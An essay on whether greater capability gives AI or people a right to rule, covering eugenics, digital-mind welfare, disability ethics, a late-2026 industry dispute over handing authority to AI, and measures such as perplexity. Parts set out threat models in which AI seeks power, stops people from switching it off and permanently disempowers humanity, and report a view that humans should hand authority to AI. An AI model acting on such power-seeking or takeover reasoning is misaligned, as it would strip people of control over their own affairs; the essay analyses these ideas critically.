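People who make the AI risk argument have to reject the claim that capability confers a right to rule, at least for machines. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be far more capable than any human, and they want governments to prevent anyone from building one. If capability did confer that right, they would be trying to keep a rightful ruler from power, but they think we would owe such a machine no obedience.

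People who use the paperclip maximiser as a warning have to reject the claim that the most capable being is always the most valuable, because the warning would make no sense to someone who believed it.

This is good evidence about the argument but weaker evidence about the people who make it. People are often inconsistent, so someone can deny that machines earn authority by being clever and still look down on people with low test scores. Some members of these movements did rank people by IQ.

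### Machines as successors

Other people would welcome a more capable successor. Daniel Faggella, who organised the "Worthy Successor" symposium, wants humans to give way to a posthuman intelligence that is both capable and morally valuable. He comes close to the bridge premise, but he lists moral value separately, which would be unnecessary if capability guaranteed it.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argued in a 2025 interview that the most intelligent things will inevitably gain resources and power. He suggested that people could think of AI as their offspring and be proud of it. The first claim is a prediction, and the second appeals to kinship. A parent can be proud of a child and hope the child does well without believing that the most intelligent child should own everything.

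*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives a more developed argument about what would happen if AI systems whose interests matter morally had stronger claims than ours. It begins with Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. If the right action is always the one that produces the most total well-being, everyone should be sacrificed to the monster.

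Shulman and Bostrom replace the monster with two kinds of being. A super-beneficiary is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A super-patient has a higher moral status than a human, so its suffering counts for more than the same amount of human suffering.

Most of the paper is about super-beneficiaries, and its argument has little to do with intelligence, because a machine could have all the advantages it describes without being very intelligent. Suppose the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy could then support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than we do, and so have many more experiences each day, or feel more intense pleasure than humans can.

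Shulman and Bostrom give an example that shows how welfare and ability can differ. On some theories, a life goes well if the person's preferences are satisfied. An engineer could then build a mind that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars. Its preferences would be completely and permanently satisfied without it doing anything. Such a mind would have almost no ability to change the world, so it could rank near the top by welfare and near the bottom by capability. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that philosophers who exclude unreasonable preferences might not count this one.

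Shulman and Bostrom come nearer to the bridge premise in a few places. On some theories, knowledge and achievement are part of a good life, and a superintelligence could have much more of both. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that moral status depends on psychological capacities, and that a being with superhuman capacities could therefore have superhuman status. Shulman and Bostrom call this possibility controversial, since others hold that humans already have full moral status, which nothing can exceed. They also say that moral significance increases from insect-like minds to vast superintelligent ones. But they don't think every ability counts. Much of the human brain processes detailed images, yet people who are blind have the same moral status as people with perfect vision.

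If super-beneficiaries already existed, simple utilitarianism, which counts only total well-being, would tell us to give them everything and "let humanity perish" once we were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom instead propose giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing, and humans could still be far richer than they are today, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger. The difficulty is stopping the stronger side from breaking the agreement later.

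*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse two ways in which digital minds could outweigh us, individually and by number. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but one of their reasons for expecting such beings is that digital minds will be very numerous. A hundred people on a sinking ship have a stronger claim to rescue than one person on another, although none of the hundred is worth more than that person. The argument from numbers therefore does not depend on ranking some minds above others.

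The same is true of Shulman and Bostrom's argument about political power. Digital minds could copy themselves until they were an enormous majority, and democratic principles would then entitle them to govern. That right would come from giving every mind an equal vote, rather than from giving more power to the more capable. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes copies of themselves might have to share a single vote with the copies.

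Shulman and Bostrom consider one method that would reward power directly. Because decision theory gives no common scale for comparing how strongly two agents want things, one could weight each agent's wishes by its bargaining strength. They object that this comes "perilously close" to saying that might makes right, and that it gives no guidance to people who want to help the weak.

The paper is still open to the eugenics critique. It considers a future in which one population gives way to another because the newcomers use resources better, and a critic could find that as objectionable as a ranking by IQ. Shulman and Bostrom also raise the opposite worry, asking whether favouring humans over digital minds with equal moral status would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. But a critic who attacks their view for ranking intelligence misreads it.

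### Cognitive disability and moral status

Philosophers have debated for decades whether moral status depends on mental capacity, which is a version of the bridge premise. The people who would rank lowest by capacity are alive today. The debate bears directly on the eugenics critique because eugenicists did most harm to people they judged mentally deficient.

The debate grew out of arguments about animals. Many people think it acceptable to use chimpanzees in painful experiments, but never humans. If their reason is that humans have higher mental capacities, they have to explain why it is also wrong to experiment on humans who lack those capacities. As the philosopher Jeff McMahan recalls in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), those who introduced this comparison wanted to help animals. They took for granted that people with severe cognitive limitations are inviolable,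 and concluded that common beliefs about animals were inconsistent.

Someone who is sure that moral status depends on mental capacity may instead conclude that some humans have a lower status than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* calls this "a kind of philosophical blowback". McMahan and Peter Singer, among others, compare humans with the most significant cognitive disabilities to animals of similar or greater ability. Critics, including Licia Carlson and Eva Feder Kittay, find these comparisons unnecessary and offensive.

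McMahan holds that only a being's own psychological capacities, not its membership in the human species, can give it the special moral status of a person. Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, replies that relationships matter too, and that being someone's child has a moral significance that no list of capacities can capture. McMahan could answer that an orphan without friends matters as much as anyone else, but Kittay can say that the orphan is still a mother's child.

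The table compares three kinds of view.

| What moral status depends on | Two adults who differ in ability | A person with a profound cognitive disability | A conscious superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological capacity, without limit | Possibly unequal | Lower than other people | Higher than any human |
| Passing a threshold of capacity | Equal | Possibly below the threshold | Equal to humans |
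| Relationships | Equal | Equal | Depends on its ties to others |

A superintelligence has more worth than us simply because of its greater capacities only if moral status rises with capacity without limit. On a threshold view, Einstein and an average adult have equal status, which rules out most of what Galton wanted to say. But this view leaves people with profound disabilities unprotected, and they were most at risk from eugenic policies. A relational view protects them, but it may not reserve the highest status for humans, because Shulman and Bostrom point out that we could come to have closer ties with AI assistants and advisers than with strangers on the other side of the world.

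*Discoursive humanity as a transcendental basis for cognitive disability ethics and policies* argues that neither McMahan nor Kittay can prove their case. It holds that the real justification for each position is a deeply held conviction about who must belong to the community of moral equals, and that philosophers would do better to discuss those convictions openly. If this is right, nobody can establish or refute the bridge premise from neutral ground.

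Defenders therefore can't claim that no serious thinker connects mental capacity with moral status, since McMahan, Singer and Kagan all do. But the capacities these philosophers discuss are not the same as skill at achieving goals. McMahan accepts that many psychological capacities have no bearing on moral status. A program that played perfect chess and felt nothing would have great ability in its domain but, on most views, no moral status. A few philosophers consider whether an agent with goals but no consciousness could matter morally. Even if it could, being better at achieving those goals would not obviously make it matter more.

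### Fear of a superior mind

Cave suggests that the old belief that intelligence gives a right to rule also shapes fears about AI. Since Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, Western writers have imagined intelligent machines rising up against their makers. Cave finds this unsurprising in a culture that inherited Aristotle's argument that some people are natural masters and others natural slaves. By that reasoning, if intelligence makes someone a master, a more intelligent machine would make us its slaves. H. G. Wells had already told a similar story about Martians in *The War of the Worlds*.

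In Cave's view, people at the top of the old hierarchy must give up either their position to the machines or the belief that justified it. People lower down may worry less, because others who claim to be superior already oppress them. One could test this by asking whether fear of superintelligence is rarer among groups the hierarchy ranked low and strongest among people who think the intelligent deserve to be in charge.

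The explanation fits *The Terminator* better than it fits the AI risk argument. A paperclip maximiser would have no use for us as slaves and wouldn't need to rank itself above us. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a machine that kills people as a side effect of pursuing something else, much as builders can destroy an anthill without believing that humans naturally rank above ants.

A further reply is that predicting who will have power doesn't justify their having it. A villager who warns that a better-armed neighbour could seize the valley isn't saying that the neighbour has a right to it, and she may be urging everyone to build a wall. Writers on AI risk likewise make a causal claim when they say that intelligence tends to bring control over events, and that claim could be true even if Aristotle was wrong about everything else.

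This reply is correct in principle, but people have often conflated the two claims. Cave describes how European colonial powers conquered with superior technology and then cited the technology as proof of a superior intellect that entitled them to rule. Kipling called colonised peoples "Half-devil and half-child", which implied that governing them was a duty. Even if someone says only that the more capable will win, listeners may take them to mean that the more capable should win.

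The belief that machines will inevitably take over now seems fairly common in the AI industry. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls it the "silent consensus". In the Harvard lecture from which Ball (2026) adapted *The Silent Consensus*, he said that people agree on it because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball despises this consensus and thinks its supporters have overestimated how quickly AI would displace people. Yet he conceded that if companies run by AI began to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism might have to go. If he meant that those principles would lose their justification, and not just their influence, he was letting the outcome of a competition decide what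 is right.

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with the same mixture of prediction and resignation. An employee of a large AI laboratory told her that humanity would end up permanently ruled by a superintelligent AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. He said that this was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. He didn't claim that the AI would deserve to rule. But if people in his position stop looking for alternatives, their prediction could help bring about a government that none of them thinks is justified.

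### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026 this became a public argument between the heads of the largest AI companies. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company, so it is hard to tell how many employees hold this view.

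Mills also attributed to Dario Amodei a version of the argument that refusing to hand control to AI becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters demonstrably better than any person. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if the cars prove safer than human drivers. Amodei had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but also that in many cases they would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

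Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said that even if a central authority could make decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. His reply directly rejects the premise that the more capable are entitled to rule.

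Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is sound where people can take the task back from the AI. Unlike Aristotle's natural slave, who can't dismiss his master, a patient who lets a surgeon operate can still refuse the next operation.

It is harder to apply to an idea in Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which imagines an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. Amodei presented this economy as only one possibility and suggested that the AI's judgements could derive from human values. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier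 remarks on the subject, though Castro reports that he pointed to other essays and interviews in which he had supported democratic oversight. Axios stood by its report.

Handing over many separate tasks could also add up to handing over government. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People may then keep the legal right to reverse a decision but no longer understand it well enough to know when they should.

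Amodei's rivals argued for keeping humans in control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human agency "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Five days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They evidently expect more capable AI to gain more power, and want to limit its capability because they don't think being more capable would make that power legitimate.

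None of these executives said that a superintelligence would have a right to rule because of its intelligence. Some Anthropic employees reportedly come closest, but as Mills describes their view, people should hand over authority because they would be safer and healthier. Critics have good reason to be suspicious of this argument too. Aristotle also said that natural slaves were better off under a master, and colonial governments claimed to benefit the people they ruled. Those rulers judged the benefits themselves and never asked for consent. A handover that people had voted for and could reverse would be different, but one that a few companies arranged on everyone's behalf would look much more like the older cases, whatever the machine's abilities.

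The governor of Maryland, Wes Moore, cited the Book of Genesis, telling Axios that God gave dominion over the earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". His argument would justify human rule however intelligent machines became. People who don't share his faith need another reason. If they think humans may rule over other animals because we are more intelligent, they have accepted the bridge premise and will find it hard to explain why a more intelligent machine may not rule over us.

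## Whether the AI risk argument needs a concept of intelligence

People who argue that AI could be catastrophic might avoid much of this dispute by dropping the word "intelligence". Restating their argument without it is also a good test of the defence from decision theory. If the argument is just as strong without the word, the origin of the idea of intelligence matters much less.

### An explosion without intelligence

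The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. He imagined a machine that could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers notes that the argument assumes that there is such a thing as intelligence and that we can compare it between systems. He then restates the argument without either assumption.

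He replaces intelligence with two capacities. G is any capacity that helps to create more of itself. Programming ability is a plausible example, since a better programmer may be able to write a program that programs better still. H is any capacity we care about, such as the ability to do science or make weapons. The restated argument goes like this:

1. We can create systems that have more G than we do.
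2. Among the systems that follow, any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
3. In those systems, enough G brings as much H as you like.
4. So unless something prevents it, there will be systems whose G and H far exceed human levels.

The first and last lines still compare machines with humans. Line 2 compares machines only with one another, line 3 connects two capacities, and no line compares one person with another.

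Suppose the first system has 10% more G than its human makers, and each generation adds another 10%. G will have grown a hundredfold after 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, G will never rise more than about 21% above the human level. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious threat to line 2, though he thinks it more likely that people or machines will decide not to continue.

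Chalmers does compare people when he defends line 2. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability separated Alan Turing from an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak evidence for the same reason that Galton's pedigrees were. Turing also had a Cambridge education and gifted colleagues, so his results don't show how much his ability contributed. The argument doesn't need this example, because someone could test line 2 by checking whether better programs produce proportionately better successors.

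Another problem with line 2 is that it requires G to come in amounts. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, criticizes AI companies for talking about intelligence as if it did. He points out that someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, because the score only places people relative to one another. Chalmers concedes that if his original argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Replacing intelligence with programming ability doesn't help until someone explains what 10% more programming ability is. Measuring how quickly a system finishes a program would give meaningful ratios, but Chalmers treats speed as separate from intelligence.

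Line 3 of the restatement also makes explicit a step that the word "intelligence" used to hide. In Good's version, intelligence served as both G and H, so nobody had to argue that a machine good at designing machines would be good at anything else. Chalmers points out that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines, so a system could become very good at programming and remain bad at diplomacy. His argument needs the connection to hold only in some type of system that we could build, and he calls its extent an open question.

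Elsewhere in the paper, Chalmers mentions a version of the bridge premise. He writes that one could make a case for machines replacing us if "the objective value of lives is tied to intelligence and complexity". He doesn't endorse this view, and the explosion argument doesn't use it. The view loses most of its appeal if we replace "intelligence" with "programming ability", since hardly anyone thinks better programmers have more valuable lives.

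### Power-seeking AI

Chalmers's argument concerns how machines might become very capable. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out why that would be dangerous. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as research, military strategy or persuasion.
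- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans to reach objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: their model is reasonably accurate about what they could achieve by gaining and keeping power.

He then argues in six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it.

| Premise | Comparison between machines and humans |
|---|---|
| 1. It will become possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties. | Yes, with the best humans at certain tasks |
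| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. | None |
| 3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but look attractive to deploy anyway. | None (it compares two kinds of machine) |
| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion's worth. | None |
| 5. Some of this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | Yes, of who prevails |
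| 6. That would be an existential catastrophe. | None |

The fourth premise relies on the idea that power is useful for almost any objective. A system with a goal has a reason to get money and computing power, and to stop people from switching it off. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He put the chance that all six premises would come true by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% the following year.

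The first premise compares performances at tasks. The best military strategist may be a poor chemist, so "the best humans" are different people for different tasks, and the premise doesn't rank them on a single scale. It could even omit the reference to the best humans. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which adapts Carlsmith's argument, refers only to "capable, misaligned AI systems" in its premise about power-seeking.

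The argument needs the comparison in the fifth premise because it is about a conflict that humans lose. But, like the villager's warning about a better-armed neighbour, the comparison is a prediction about who would win, and it doesn't imply that they should. Each machine also doesn't have to be better than each person, since a very large number of mediocre systems might win too.

Brock's objection weakens Carlsmith's argument much less than it weakens Chalmers's. Brock mentions the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Diamond is one step above corundum on this scale but about four times as hard. The ranking is still enough to tell whether a diamond will scratch a window. Similarly, Carlsmith needs to know whether a system is capable enough to take power from people, not how many times more capable it is.

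Carlsmith's account is a problem for the defence from decision theory, because it is a prominent version of the AI risk argument that doesn't use the goal-achievement definition of intelligence. He uses "intelligence" as shorthand for a loose cluster of abilities, such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He says in a footnote that he does not mean "optimization power" or "achieving objectives", and he tries not to rely on modelling agents as utility maximisers. His list looks more like the sentence that Microsoft's researchers took from Gottfredson than like anything in von Neumann.

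However, Carlsmith says anyone who dislikes the word "intelligence" can replace it with the list, and his six premises don't contain the word. A stronger defence would therefore be that the AI risk argument depends on claims about what certain systems could do and needs no theory of intelligence, whether from decision theory or psychology.

Carlsmith does lose a popular analogy by making this substitution. Some people argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because we are more intelligent, and that we should therefore be wary of building something more intelligent than ourselves. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

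He also doesn't assume that humans should always keep power. He objects to losing it to systems that we no longer control and that impose the loss on us. This lets him avoid claiming that humans deserve to rule because they are the most intelligent species.

### Naming the dangers

AI companies already do something similar when they decide which systems are too dangerous to release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers have published safety frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

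Evaluators can test for such a capability by asking novices to work through a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. Suppose 5 out of 50 succeed without the model and 15 out of 50 succeed with it, so that access triples the success rate. This comparison between similar groups of novices doesn't measure whether the model is more intelligent than a novice, or whether one novice is more intelligent than another.

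Other tests still compare machines with people. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes Anthropic's August 2026 report, which deals with each type of risk separately. Anthropic's report includes a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers. An unreleased model scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for an earlier one. The test measures whether a machine can do the researchers' work, which has no bearing on what they are worth.

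Anthropic tests for this partly because it wants to know whether AI is speeding up AI research, which is close to asking whether AI has Chalmers's capacity G. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of this research AI performs. METR, an outside evaluator, also studied the question. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative, because it could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Naming a capacity precisely makes it possible to investigate, but doesn't guarantee that outsiders can check the answer.

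### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a more general measure. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. If a model always gives the next word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely words. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss, and lower is better. OpenAI measures loss on its own source code, and KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on that code.

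Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity has almost nothing in common with an IQ test. It measures how well a model predicts a text, and needs no human test-takers or population average. The phrase is only a comparison, but it is a good example of what worries Cave, because OpenAI used the language of intelligence testing to explain a measure from information theory to the public.

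The phrase also makes a gap in the proposal harder to see. OpenAI wants to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people", but perplexity is not a meaningful way to compare models with people. Programmers guessing the next token of OpenAI's code would probably do worse than models too weak to endanger anyone. The comparison therefore needs a different measure. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants to base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what the models do, which is a question about human control and doesn't require ranking minds.

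OpenAI adds that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Critics of eugenics may ask how human abilities would grow. Education and better tools would count, but so might the embryo selection that Bostrom considered. The principle makes the permitted power of machines depend partly on human ability, though it doesn't call for embryo selection or anything like it.

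Constantin also notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, called OpenAI's two principles "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The first is that it covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems or being helpful. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of Kaplan's figures:

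| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models but ranks third on the index, while o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Perplexity measures what Yudkowsky and Soares call prediction but not what they call steering, the ability that makes a system with the wrong goals dangerous.

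According to oaoage, Kaplan also objects that developers could shift the number by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best such models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to those models, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into the other methods.

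thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still finds the measure useful but quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. This is Chalmers's third line again. A single number can warn people about weapons or persuasion only if they know how it is connected with those abilities, and they have to discover that by testing the abilities themselves.

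Anthropic's index is closer to psychometrics than perplexity is. It is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests using item response theory (hugobowne, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). Psychometricians developed this method for human examinations. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty typically has an even chance of answering correctly. The method lets Anthropic compare models that have taken different tests.

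The company that based its measure on information theory described it as IQ, while its rival used psychologists' methods to rank software. Neither score ranks people. Someone could give human volunteers the same tests and place them on Anthropic's scale, but that would be a separate decision, and an argument about dangerous machines doesn't require it.

### Systems with no defined purpose

Gebru and Torres have an objection that doesn't depend on how anyone defines intelligence or on the concept's link to Galton. They argue that engineers make a product safe by first deciding what it is for and under what conditions it should work. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows roughly what traffic it will carry. Nobody can test a system this way if it is supposed to do anything for anyone, so Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead.

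*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 paper by sixteen researchers, extends the complaint from products to research. It describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One, "generality debt", is relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about engineering or about what society needs. The paper also lists eight things that researchers mean by "general". A system might be general because it performs many tasks chosen in advance, because people can train it for any task, or because it copes with data unlike what it saw in training. A system could have one of these properties without the others, so a developer who promises generality without saying which kind makes a claim that is very hard to refute.

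The paper also warns against presuming that goals such as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence are value-neutral. It recommends specific goals, a variety of approaches, and including more disciplines and communities in setting goals. If the field needs one unifying goal, the paper suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is attractive but at least as vague as AGI, and an engineer could not test a product against either.

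The obvious reply is that companies are building general systems anyway, and people are using them. OpenAI says that AI already helps find treatments for diseases, start businesses and defend against cyberattacks. A government that has to decide whether such systems are safe can't wait for their makers to settle on a single purpose.

A system with no single purpose can still be tested for some hazards. Laptop manufacturers, for example, can check that the battery won't catch fire. The tests in safety frameworks similarly look for a particular hazard in a system that people may use for anything. Gebru and Torres are right that such tests can't show that the system is safe overall, because a list of hazards contains only those that somebody thought of. This limit is also the best reason for describing some risks in general terms. Carlsmith's three properties pick out systems that could find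 harmful ways of getting power that nobody had listed.

Critics can answer that this treats the companies' decision to build general systems as something no one can change. Governments could require AI companies, like drug companies, to show that a product is safe for a stated use before selling it. Doctors can prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, so even this rule would not confine a general system to one purpose, but it would give testers a specific use to start with.

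Someone who supports such a rule may still need general terms for the systems it fails to stop. Torres wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and the law would have to define the term. Carlsmith's properties would be a better basis for that definition than a score on any intelligence scale, because they describe what the machine could do to people.
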